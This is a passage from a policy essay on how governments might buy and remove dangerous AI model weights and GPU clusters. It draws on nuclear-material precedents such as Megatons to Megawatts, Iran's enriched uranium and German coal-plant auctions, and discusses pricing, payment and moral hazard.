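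By October Vance was suggesting that Iran could reduce its enrichment. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step. If he had dropped it, the American position was now close to what Iran had offered before the war. But Iran's position had hardened. Mohsen Rezaei, who became head of its national security council in August, called the enriched uranium a major national asset. In an interview released on November 11, he said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of it and had told Russia, the most likely destination, of the decision. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei had already said that "surrender is not in our vocabulary", according to Cregor's *Iran rules out removal of enriched uranium* (2026).

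These statements rule out sending the uranium abroad but not diluting it in Iran, the minimum in the memorandum. On December 5 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations. In an interview published the same day, a naval commander threatened to sink American ships if they came near the coast. Diluting the uranium in Iran therefore looks like the most plausible outcome if there is a deal, though there was no sign that one was close.

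Even that would need inspectors, and Iran has its own reason to keep them out. In November its mission in Vienna complained that it had no assurance that information given to the IAEA would not guide future attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away, and noted that the IAEA had lost track of the HEU for about 18 months. Inspectors may well be able to enter the sites safely, but an accurate list of where the uranium is would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and that the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing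 began. The declaration is very unlikely to have caused an attack on that scale, but the timing probably made Iran less willing to declare anything else.

### Whether Syria surrendered its uranium

In August 2026, two reports about Syria appeared to contradict each other. *Syria agrees to surrender Assad-era nuclear material to IAEA* (Hoare and Smeisem, 2026) reported that Syria had agreed to hand over material left from the secret programme of its deposed president, Bashar al-Assad, under a deal brokered by the United States. It cited American and Israeli officials who had spoken to Axios. Israel had been threatening for weeks to bomb Syrian facilities. A week later, *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shibani, speaking beside the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, had said the material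 would stay in Syrian custody and that Syria had the right to use it for peaceful purposes.

The most likely explanation is that Syria disclosed the uranium but kept it. The IAEA normally inspects, measures and seals material without taking it away, so "handing over" could mean placing it under the agency's supervision. Al-Shibani said custody would be subject to the IAEA's guarantees, and Grossi said the agency had gained access after Syria told it about the site. Alternatively, the officials may have overstated the deal, or Syria may have changed its mind.

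Supervision may be enough here. An American official said the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, which would need full enrichment before use in a nuclear weapon. The arrangement also let each government give its public an acceptable explanation.

### Six motives

The cases suggest six things to ask about a holder: how useful the material is, how much prestige it carries, whether the holder fears attack, whether it trusts the buyer, which outsiders can block a deal, and what its own politics allow. The table gives rough ratings for the first four.

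| Holder | Practical use | Prestige | Fear of attack | Distrust of the buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2012 | Some | Low | Low | Low | Gave up its HEU |
| Libya, 2009 | None | High | Low | Some | Gave way after a month |
| Belarus, 2011 | Low | High | Low | High | Suspended the agreement |
| South Africa | Low | High | Low | Some | Kept its HEU |
| Russia, 2016 | Some | Some | Low | High | Suspended, then withdrew |
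| Iran, 2026 | High, as leverage | High | High | High | Refuses export |
| Syria, 2026 | Low | Some | High | Some | Accepts inspectors, keeps custody |

How much a holder needs its material is a poor predictor of whether it will give it up. Ukraine gave up uranium that its scientists wanted to keep, while Belarus and South Africa kept material they barely needed. Distrust of the buyer is a better predictor. Inferring that distrust from the refusal itself would be circular, but in Belarus the order of events supports the link, because the country agreed to give up its material and suspended the agreement after coming under sanctions.

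Fear of attack can make a holder more willing to cooperate or less. Israeli threats probably hurried Syria into accepting inspectors, but bombing made Iran less willing to reveal what it had. A threat gives a holder a reason to settle only if settling would end the danger. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still promising in October to topple Iran's government, so an American promise of safety could not reassure Tehran much. Israel could in effect block a deal from outside, as Russia might have done over Kazakhstan's uranium.

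Domestic politics limits the buyer as well as the seller. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) notes that the June memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Congress wrote many of those sanctions into law, and only Congress can repeal them. A president can waive them, but the next president can cancel the waivers.

### Creditors and small developers

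The creditors of a bankrupt cloud firm should be the easiest AI holders to persuade. They only want to sell its chips, and national pride isn't involved. Suppose a failed firm owes $150 million to lenders who have first claim on its cluster. A government bids $155 million and another buyer bids $160 million. The lenders get all their money either way and would probably prefer whichever sale closes first. The firm's other creditors would share the extra $5 million, so they may object to the government's bid, and a bankruptcy judge will usually want the best offer for everyone.

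Creditors of a bankrupt AI firm have something like the vetoes in the nuclear cases, but courts have procedures for settling their claims. The data centre's landlord may claim unpaid rent, and a leasing company may own some of the chips. Customers may have stored their own model weights on the machines, and the firm has no right to sell those weights. Settling these claims can take months, and unpaid guards may leave in the meantime, so a government might have to pay for security before it owns any of the weights or chips.

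A small developer is more like the Kharkiv institute. The model may be its main asset and its founders' best work, and selling the weights could put it out of business. Cash suits founders who want to leave the field. Some will, but others might accept a replacement, such as paid access to a similar model on a well-guarded company's servers and enough computing power for harmless research. As in Kharkiv, the staff would keep their jobs and give up only what was dangerous.

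Holders may also be afraid to ask for help, because they would have to admit that they have something dangerous and cannot protect it. Officials might investigate, customers might leave, and thieves might hear about the weak security. This is a small version of Iran's complaint about inspectors. A register of insecure holders would be very useful to thieves, so the agency that collects these admissions has to show that it can keep them secret. It would also help if a different agency handled punishment. Mette, the plant director in Kazakhstan, could approach an American diplomat because the diplomat had no power to prosecute him.

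Investors can block a sale even if the founders want it. They may hope the next model will be worth far more, and a government's interest could strengthen that hope.

### The cryptography request

Leading AI laboratories have the most to lose from giving up a model, because their business depends on what their models can do. No government is known to have asked one to surrender its weights for safety reasons. The closest evidence comes from early December 2026, when the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). While testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that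 protects the internet.

The companies replied publicly on December 5 with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had told the government about the weaknesses before announcing them, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

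This looks like partial consent, similar to Syria's. The companies limited who could see and use the dangerous results, but they did not publicly agree to stop producing them. The models that found the weaknesses presumably still exist and could find more. The companies may have begun a pause without announcing it, and the request is known only from a newspaper report. We therefore cannot infer from their response what they would do if ordered to stop or offered a large payment.

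A laboratory that keeps a discovery secret loses some prestige, but one that stops the research could lose a lead over its competitors. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a version of this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strong for finding weaknesses that defenders can then repair, but weaker for a model whose main danger is theft, because leaving the file on a badly protected server does not help defenders repair anything.

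The two companies also answered together. Each has less to fear from a restriction that also binds its closest rival, so a government might have more success asking several laboratories at once rather than one by one. A joint agreement might need protection from competition law, and it would still leave out laboratories in other countries.

### States and thieves

A state that holds a dangerous model has most of the motives for refusing to give it up. It may want the model for its own hackers or soldiers, regard it as a national achievement and suspect that the buyer will keep a similar one. The South African objection would come up immediately if the United States asked a smaller country to delete weights while American companies kept better models. A rule that bound both sides equally might help, but Russia and the United States had one for plutonium, and it broke down during their quarrel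 over Ukraine.

Iran's refusal suggests asking such a state for less than removal. The state could keep the model in its own data centre, under agreed limits and outside inspection. Down-blending is only a partial parallel, because a state could secretly keep an unrestricted copy of its model. This arrangement would mainly suit a state that worries about theft or accidents and does not want to deceive the inspectors.

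A thief's agreement to sell model weights means very little, because the thief may keep a copy. The buyer has to trust a criminal to delete the weights, whereas in the nuclear cases the seller had to trust the buyer to pay. Ransomware gangs also demand money to erase data they have stolen, and when police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid.

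## Setting the price and the form of payment

Once a holder is willing to sell, the two sides must agree on a price and a form of payment. Kazakhstan gave up its uranium before settling most of its compensation, but few owners will trust a buyer that much. Agreeing on a price may not be enough to keep a deal going. In the largest purchase of weapons uranium ever made, American and Russian negotiators settled the price within three months of signing the agreement. Their governments then spent nine years keeping disputes about money from ending the deal.

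### The uranium from 20,000 warheads

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the purchase in a newspaper article in October 1991, as Pavlov and Rybachenkov recount in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*. Russia would dilute uranium from its dismantled warheads, and American power stations would use it as fuel. In February 1993 the two governments signed an agreement, which became known as Megatons to Megawatts, covering 500 tonnes of HEU over 20 years, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia insisted on diluting the uranium itself, partly because the exact composition of its weapons uranium was secret. This also kept its nuclear workers employed.

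The US government appointed the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which it owned at the time, as the buyer, and the Russian government appointed Tenex as the seller. According to Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, the price was the last point they settled, in May 1993. It was $82.10 per separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort that goes into enriching uranium.

The United States did not let USEC sign the contract until January 1994. Ukraine wanted compensation for the HEU in the warheads it was sending to Russia, so the United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel. Russia repaid the advance in LEU.

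### Two prices for one shipment

A power company normally pays for low-enriched uranium (LEU) in two parts. It buys natural uranium from a mining company and has it delivered to an enrichment plant, then pays the plant to enrich it. Enrichment makes up about two thirds of the LEU's value, and the natural uranium makes up the rest.

According to Timbie, in a full year of the deal Russia mixed 30 tonnes of HEU with 885 tonnes of uranium enriched to 1.5%, producing 915 tonnes of LEU. The LEU contained 5.5 million SWU of enrichment work, worth about $450 million, and natural uranium worth about $250 million. Diluting the HEU with natural uranium would have been simpler but would have left too much of two unwanted isotopes in the fuel. Making the 1.5% uranium used about 4 million SWU, so the process was a very inefficient way to produce fuel and made sense only as a way to get rid of weapons uranium.

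An older trade dispute made the natural uranium hard to pay for. In its last months, the Soviet Union had sold uranium in the United States for as much as 70% less than the American price. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026), Newton, a lawyer who worked for one of the traders, explains how his employer borrowed uranium from American power companies, sold it, and later replaced it with cheaper Soviet uranium. American mining companies and a union of enrichment workers complained of dumping. In October 1992 the American and Russian governments agreed on limits. Enrichment work from Russian weapons uranium could enter the United States freely, but Russia could sell no natural uranium there while the market price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that.

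When deliveries began in 1995, USEC supplied its customers with Russian LEU instead of enriching the natural uranium they had already sent. The customers' uranium piled up. Russia received no payment for its own natural uranium, because USEC's contract required it to pay only when it used or sold that uranium, or when the deal ended in 2013.

A 1996 American law set quotas on uranium sales, but it also opened the market a little. It gave Russia ownership of the leftover uranium and let it sell an amount equal to about 4% of the American market in 1998, rising to 37% by 2009. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former Russian officials, blame the law's strict quotas for the problem, but Russia had already gone unpaid since the first deliveries.

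### An agent with a reason to buy less

USEC was a poor choice of buyer because it also enriched uranium itself. *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (Falkenrath, 1996) puts its production cost at about $60 per SWU, a figure lowered by hidden government subsidies. Each unit USEC bought from Russia at $82 replaced one of its own and cut its profit by about $22. Russia was also a competitor, and the imports left USEC's two plants with even more spare capacity. Falkenrath blamed the officials who had given USEC exclusive control of a security programme, rather than USEC for acting like a business.

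Neff later calculated that until 2000 USEC made about $30 on each Russian unit, because it could resell the units at high prices under old contracts. Both calculations could be right, since USEC could make money on Russian uranium and still prefer to sell more of its own. Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* reports that in 1996 Russia offered to increase deliveries to 18 tonnes of HEU a year, but USEC refused to take more than 12.

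In July 1998 the government sold USEC to private investors for about $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a study by Congress's auditors. To make the company more attractive, the Energy Department had given it nearly 73 million pounds of natural uranium. A month before the sale, three Western companies had reached a preliminary agreement to buy Russia's leftover uranium. They backed out after learning that USEC planned to sell more than 60 million pounds by 2005, which they expected to push prices down. According to the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton in September that he was about to announce the end of the deal. Clinton talked him out of it by promising a solution.

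### The $325 million rescue

In October 1998, Congress provided $325 million to buy about 10,500 tonnes of natural uranium left over from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries, or $31 per kilogram. The Energy Department also promised to keep this uranium, and a slightly larger amount of its own, off the market for ten years. Although the natural uranium was not the danger, Russia would probably have stopped delivering the diluted weapons uranium without the payment.

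The payment helped bring about a wider settlement in March 1999, known as the feed agreement because natural uranium is fed into enrichment plants. Cameco of Canada, Cogema of France and Nukem of Germany got options to buy most of the natural uranium from future deliveries, at a price tied to the market, with a minimum. Russia could take back whatever they did not buy.

At first the companies bought very little because the market price was below the minimum, and Russia had to pay to ship most of the uranium home. When prices rose, the companies used their options. By late 2003 Russia wanted to keep the returned uranium because it needed it to dilute more HEU.

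GAO counted five interruptions in deliveries between 1995 and 2000. Three were about the unsold uranium, and one was about faulty shipping cylinders. The other happened because Noga, a Swiss company, claimed that Russia owed it money and went to court in the United States, where it could have seized the uranium payments. Russia stopped shipments in May 2000 and resumed them after Clinton issued an order protecting the deal's money and uranium from Russia's creditors. The buyer of a bankrupt AI firm's chips could face a similar problem if other creditors claim the payment.

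### The dispute over the 2002 price

USEC paid Russia a fixed price that rose with inflation, reaching $90.42 per SWU in 2001, while market prices fell for much of that time. In 1999 the company threatened to resign as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. The government began interviewing replacements, and USEC dropped the demand.

USEC then tried to pay Russia less. In May 2000 it proposed a formula that averaged three years of market prices and took off 12% to 13%. A month later it announced that it would close one of its two plants, and in December it filed a trade complaint against its European competitors. Both steps pushed up American prices. Neff calculated that by mid-2001 USEC would have paid Russia about $73 under the formula and resold at about $105.

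The old price expired at the end of 2001, and USEC demanded a 15% cut, to about $77. In a letter reported by Nuclear Engineering International, the Energy Department warned the company that an interruption in shipments could put American strategic interests at risk. USEC's president replied that talk of a fuel shortage was "unwarranted and disingenuous". USEC paid the 2001 price for another year, and in June 2002 both governments approved a market formula for the remaining deliveries. The formula kept a discount but included a review to ensure that Russia received at least $7.5 billion for the enrichment work by 2013.

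Neff was right that USEC had too much power over the price, but his fear that a bad bargain would end the programme did not come true. Russia delivered the last of the 500 tonnes' worth of uranium in 2013. By then USEC had received more than 250 shipments, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013).

A government could repeat the USEC mistake with AI by asking a large cloud company to buy stranded chips, or a leading laboratory to buy a competitor's weights. These companies have the necessary skills, but they would profit from paying too little, buying too slowly or keeping the best equipment for themselves. An agent that earns a fixed fee would be safer, and the government should have another agent ready to replace it.

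### Why the totals range from $8 billion to $17 billion

The published figures for the deal cover different things. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by USEC's successor Centrus Energy, puts the payments for enrichment at more than $8 billion, or more than $12 billion including the natural uranium the company handed over to Tenex. Interfax's *Russia could receive $17 billion from megatons-to-megawatts deal* (2013) gives Tenex's 2013 estimate of Russia's total revenue as $17 billion, including uranium that it took back. About $13 billion of this was foreign currency.

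| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $8 billion | USEC's cash payments for enrichment work |
| Over $12 billion | Those payments plus natural uranium, at Centrus Energy's valuation |
| About $13 billion | Russia's foreign-currency earnings from enrichment work and uranium sales |
| About $17 billion | Those earnings plus the uranium Russia took back |

If the figures are consistent, Russia earned about $5 billion from selling natural uranium and took back another $4 billion worth. The natural uranium is therefore worth $9 billion in the Russian total but only about $4 billion in the American one. The most likely reason is that the two companies valued it at different prices, since uranium became much more expensive in the 2000s. Fox News' *US, Russia complete 'Megatons to Megawatts' program aimed at eliminating uranium* (2015) puts US spending at $17 billion, which is clearly wrong.

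The programme used public money, although Centrus Energy also says it cost taxpayers nothing. The government paid $325 million for the 1997 and 1998 uranium, and USEC, while still state-owned, paid about $157 million for the uranium from the two previous years. The government received uranium of some value for this total of about $482 million, so its net loss was less than that.

By October 2000, USEC had paid $1.6 billion for the enrichment work in fuel from 103 tonnes of HEU. That is about $15,600 per kilogram of HEU, close to the $16,000 that the United States offered Kazakhstan in 1994. Critics in Russia's parliament said the uranium was worth ten times as much, but the money mattered to a poor government, making up almost 3% of federal revenue in 1999.

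Negotiators could agree on a price without deciding what a bomb was worth, because reactor fuel has a market. Chips also have a lawful market, but dangerous model weights have no comparable one.

### Rents, resale prices and depreciation

The market for used AI chips has grown quickly, but few prices are public. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace that opened in July, privately matches buyers with sellers, and has had requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that in October 2026 a dealer offered a retired cluster of 9,600 A100s, the generation before the H100, for $59.7 million. That is about $6,200 per chip, including racks and other processors, but it is an asking price and the dealer may have had to accept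 less.

Rents are easier to find, though they vary a lot. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to a Korean news report (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Sellers will quote the advertised price, but a buyer should start from the transaction average because it reflects what customers paid.

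A chip's book value is a poor guide to what it is worth, because it depends on how long the owner chooses to spread the cost. If a company bought an H100 for $31,000 three years ago, its book value is now $15,500 if the cost is spread evenly over six years, but $7,750 if it is spread over four. The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of choosing long periods to make their profits look better. Rising rents in the summer of 2026 were evidence against him, since old chips were earning more than many people had expected. But *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rents for contracts lasting several years have been falling, and those rents matter more to a buyer who plans to keep the chips.

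A cluster's value also depends on its electricity contract and its staff. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s may draw 14 megawatts, which at $80 per megawatt-hour costs almost $10 million a year. If the owner has promised to pay for the power even if it goes unused, someone has to take over that promise, which may be easy if other companies want the site but expensive otherwise. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, notes that about 9% of data-centre chips fail each year and argues that a cluster is worth much less once the people who know how to keep it running have left.

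### What 10,000 H100s would cost

Suppose a cloud company fails and leaves a working cluster of 10,000 H100s. Customers rent each chip 80% of the time at $2.74 an hour. Power, space, staff and repairs cost $1 an hour per chip, whether or not it is rented. After these costs, each chip earns an average of 0.8 × $2.74 − $1, or about $1.19 an hour, which is about $10,400 in the first year.

If rents fall by 25% a year, the profit drops to $5,600 in the second year and $2,000 in the third, and the chips lose money in the fourth. A buyer who wants a 15% annual return would pay about $14,700 per chip today, or $147 million for the cluster. The per-chip price is about half that of a new H100 in 2025 and more than twice the asking price of the A100s.

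The cluster's value depends heavily on the starting rent. September's rent of $3.28 is 20% higher than $2.74, but using it raises the cluster's value by 50%, to $221 million, because the costs stay the same and the chips still make a small profit in the fourth year. A government that agrees on a price in September and pays in December could overpay by tens of millions of dollars, or find that the seller no longer wants to sell. A formula tied to recent transactions would reduce this risk, as it eventually did for Russian enrichment work.

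Reusing the chips is far cheaper than destroying them, provided the new operator keeps them in steady use. The table is based on an assumed price of $150 million, just above the estimated value, and rough figures for the other costs.

| | Reuse, busy 80% of the time | Reuse, busy half the time | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $150m | $150m | $150m |
| Better security, or transport and shredding | $10m | $10m | $5m |
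| Ending the power and site contracts | None | None | $20m |
| Value of computing, or of equipment sold | −$147m | −$30m | −$10m |
| Net cost | $13m | $130m | $165m |

When a cluster is half used, most of its income goes on running costs, so a government that buys one and leaves it idle loses almost as much money as it would by shredding the chips. It might recover nearly all of that money by renting the chips out through a guarded data centre.

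The purchase is meant to keep these particular chips from a dangerous owner, and the buyer can do that by holding them in a well-guarded data centre instead of destroying them. Destroying them is easier to justify where no such site exists or where another government would not trust the buyer to keep them.

### Lenders and distressed sellers

Lenders usually have the first claim on a failed company's chips. The loan that McNulty describes gave lenders the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, and rent it to others if xAI did not repay. A government therefore has to offer lenders more than they expect to earn by running a cluster or renting it out.

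Suppose the lenders to the failed cloud company are owed $180 million. In an American bankruptcy sale they can usually bid with the debt, so they could offer up to $180 million without paying any cash. Bidding that much for a cluster worth $147 million would be unwise unless they expected rents to rise. They might accept a cash offer of $150 million instead, especially if the cluster is idle, since three idle months would cost about $48 million in lost rent.

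No bankruptcy of a GPU cloud company in 2025 or 2026 appears to have produced a published price for a large H100 cluster, but there are signs of strain. Cloud companies have been taking short-term loans against their hardware, and one of them, Nebius, took a 364-day loan (Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026)). A company like this could fail even if its chips were profitable, because it might be unable to replace the loan when it came due. Faisal, citing brokers who spoke to The Information, reports that some AI developers are reselling rented computing time they could not use. At least one of these developers is financially healthy, so this is not yet evidence of forced sales.

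In an older example from bitcoin mining, the bankrupt company Core Scientific handed more than 27,000 machines to a lender in 2023 to settle a debt of about $39 million, or roughly $1,400 per machine. AI chips should hold their value better, because mining machines can do only one job and the bitcoin price had fallen sharply. But AI chips could also lose much of their value if many cloud companies failed at once. Governments and smugglers could then both buy them cheaply.

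### Putting a price on weights

Suppose the bankrupt start-up from earlier, whose unreleased model was about five months ahead of the best downloadable model, spent $100 million on training it. The founders may see this as the natural price, but it is a poor guide to what the file is worth now. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls tenfold a year, a competitor could match the model six months later for about $32 million. Paying the full training cost would also reward developers for overspending.

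Expected profit is closer to what the owner would lose by selling. If the model could earn a profit of $5 million a month and a free equivalent appeared after five months, the owner would lose $25 million. Investors will probably ask for more because they hope the company's next model will be a great success, but that depends on the team and its chips, which the company would keep if it sold only the weights. The profit forecast also comes from the seller, who has an incentive to make it optimistic.

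Resale value is harder to use for model weights than for used chips, although it seems more objective than other measures. A developer can license the same weights to ten customers, so a buyer cannot infer the cost of buying out all future sales from the price of one copy. If a model is unusually good at hacking, the highest bidder might be a criminal group or a hostile government, and matching that bid would show thieves how much the weights are worth.

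A government also needs to know the most it should pay. By the earlier calculation, removing the start-up's model gains about four and a half months. If the annual chance of theft is 10%, the chance of a theft in that time is just under 4%. If a theft would cause $1 billion of extra damage before similar models became public, removing the file is worth about $39 million, and any price between $25 million and $39 million would leave both sides better off. If the likely damage is only $500 million, the value falls to $19 million, which is below the owner's minimum of $25 million, and the government should not buy.

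Nobody can estimate that damage well, so the upper limit is much less certain than the price of a cluster. The limit also falls every week as the release of a free equivalent approaches. The government should therefore make an early offer with a short deadline instead of spending three months on a better valuation. If the start-up still has its cluster, the offer should cover both the weights and the cluster.

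### Cash, equipment and computing time

Cash is the simplest form of payment and usually the best for creditors. It is less suitable for a small developer that wants to keep working, because the money may go to its lenders and leave the founders with nothing. A seller can also use cash to buy new chips and start again.

Payment in kind gives the buyer more control. Kazakhstan received medical equipment and research projects, and Ukraine received reactor fuel. But the value of in-kind payment depends on what the recipient can do with it. In 1998 Russia owned thousands of tonnes of natural uranium in the United States that it could not sell. Five years later, Russia needed the uranium at home and insisted on keeping it.

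For a small AI developer, the best equivalent would probably be computing time in a guarded data centre or access to a safer model. A year's use of a thousand H100s would be worth about $24 million at $2.74 per chip per hour, close to the start-up's expected profit. If the government had bought a stranded cluster for reuse, it could supply the chips itself. The data centre's staff could check that the developer was not training the same dangerous model again.

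The developer may still value the offer at much less than $24 million. It might not need a thousand chips, or the safer model might refuse work that its own model did well. Letting the developer resell unused hours to approved customers would make the offer more like cash, and rented computing is already resold, which suggests that the developer could find buyers. An offer of model access should also cover later versions, because otherwise the developer gives up an asset for something that will be out of date within months.

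### Germany's auctions for closing coal plants

A government buying from many owners can have them compete in a reverse auction, in which each seller names the payment it would accept and the buyer takes the cheapest offers until it has bought enough. Germany used this method to close coal-fired power plants under a law passed in 2020. Owners of hard-coal plants and small lignite plants asked for a sum per megawatt, and the regulator favoured bids that saved the most carbon dioxide for the money. Each winner received the amount it had bid.

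In the first round, in September 2020, the regulator wanted to close 4,000 megawatts and would pay at most €165,000 per megawatt. Owners offered more capacity than the regulator needed. It bought 4,788 megawatts for €317 million, an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, or 40% of the maximum. The winners included Moorburg in Hamburg, a large plant only five years old. The energy company RWE said it would receive €216 million for two plants with a combined capacity of about 1,560 megawatts, so the other winners averaged about €31,000 per megawatt.

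In the third round, in April 2021, the regulator sought about 2,480 megawatts but received acceptable bids for only 2,133, and the average payment rose to about €103,000. With too few bidders, an owner could ask for the maximum of €155,000 and still win. The law limited this problem by lowering the maximum over time, to €89,000 in the last round. It also let the regulator close plants later without compensation, which gave owners a reason to bid early.

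Germany also found that a plant it had paid to stop selling electricity could start again. The Heyden plant, which had won in the first round, was in reserve when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, and it went back to selling electricity that August.

Chips would suit this kind of auction because buyers can compare them fairly easily. Owners could bid a price per H100-equivalent, and the government could refuse any bid above the market price. But the government would have to take the chips, since a promise to switch them off would be easier to reverse than the closure of a power plant. It would also need to limit the auction to owners with poor security or with risky buyers waiting. Otherwise, the lowest bids might come from well-guarded companies replacing old equipment, and the government would spend its money without removing much danger.

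Auctions would not work well for buying model weights. There may be only one model of a particular kind, so its owner faces no competition. If several companies hold the same file, buying the cheapest copy would leave the other companies with theirs.

### Compulsory purchase

If no price is acceptable to both sides, a government may be able to take the property and pay for it afterwards. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally set this at fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. For the 10,000 H100s, this would be around $147 million, though experts for each side would argue about rents and costs.

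The rule covers more than land. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay farmers for taking part of their raisin crop, and in 1984 it recognised that trade secrets can be property. The owner of secret model weights would therefore have a strong argument for compensation. Market value would be much harder to establish, because companies rarely sell a leading model outright. Courts usually compensate owners for the property but not for their business's future profits, so the start-up might receive less than the $25 million it expected to earn.

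The government might not have to pay in every case. In 1928 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened nearby apple orchards without paying for them. In 1952 it refused compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. The government could make a similar argument about a model that thieves were about to steal. Winning would save the government money, but other developers might then hide their models instead of asking for help.

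The main advantage of compulsory purchase is speed. The Constitution does not require the government to pay first, so it could secure a cluster in days and let a court settle the amount later. But the government does need legal authority. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without the approval of Congress. A law written in advance could specify which official decides, which kinds of chips and models are covered, and how payment is calculated.

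Seizure works much better for chips than for weights, because a developer angered by the seizure can keep a copy of the weights. A court order can make hiding a copy a crime, but officials would still not know where it is. For weights, a generous voluntary offer is therefore likely to work better, unless the owner has already refused and a theft seems close.

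## Preventing payments from creating more of the danger

A generous offer may win over one developer, but other developers will learn what a dangerous model can sell for. Officials noticed this kind of moral hazard at the first American gun buyback. In 1974, Baltimore paid $50 for any gun people brought to a police station, asked no questions and collected about 13,500 guns. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) recounts that the police commissioner asked for federal money to continue, but the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration turned him down. It reasoned that anyone who could buy a gun for less than $50 would do so and sell it to the police.

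### The cost of getting another one

The same reasoning applies to anything a government buys. If the price is higher than the cost of getting another item the buyer will accept, a seller who cares only about money will get another, whether by making it, buying it elsewhere or stealing it.

The Ulba plant could not enrich uranium, so no American offer would have led it to produce more HEU. Owners of AI chips can buy more at the market price, so a government that pays above that price will attract chips it had no reason to worry about. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so if a government paid $1 million per copy, a holder with one copy could make 20 more in a day, sell them for $20 million and keep the original.

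Gun buybacks have had a similar problem. In August 2022, a man travelled from West Virginia to a buyback in Utica, New York, with 60 small 3D-printed devices that make a gun fully automatic. The rules set a price of $350 each, including a $100 premium because the devices had no serial numbers, and he left with $21,000 in gift cards (The Independent). He said he wanted to show that buybacks are futile when people can print weapons. New York then changed its rules. Houston had already stopped accepting printed guns after paying a man $3,000 for some, according to 3DPrint.com's *Man Gets $21,000 for 3D Printed Guns in NY*.

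Police running a gun buyback can refuse 3D-printed guns because these look different from factory-made ones. Copies of a weights file are identical, so a government buying back weights cannot pay for the original and refuse the duplicates. It should offer one sum for the model, however many copies the holder surrenders, and make part of the payment conditional on no other copy turning up later.

This removes the incentive to make copies but not the incentive to train another model. It may also reward poor security if only insecure holders qualify. Suppose a company could protect its model for $2 million a year, but thinks staying insecure gives it a 20% chance each year of a buyout worth $15 million more than the model. Each year, neglecting security would save the company $2 million and bring an expected gain of $3 million from the buyout.

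### Plants that made more waste gas

Carbon credits for HFC-23 provide some of the best evidence that paying to remove a danger can lead people to create more of it. HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that forms as waste when chemical plants make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries buy emission cuts in poorer ones, and it counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

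Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules, estimated that the running costs of destroying HFC-23 were about $0.08 per credit, while credits might sell for $10 to $30. At $10 per credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned $117,000 and cost less than $1,000. The Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, had warned that the credits could bring in more than twice what the refrigerant cost to make.

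The scheme did have safeguards. To qualify, a plant had to have operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. It could earn credits only on refrigerant production up to its highest yearly total in that period, and only for waste up to 3% of production, or up to its own lowest yearly waste rate if that was lower.

Carbon Market Watch examined 163 monitoring reports from 17 plants. Most plants produced waste at or just above the rate that earned the most credits. Two plants used up their yearly allowance and produced much less waste until they could earn credits again. One cut its rate to 1.1%. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then slowed or stopped, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

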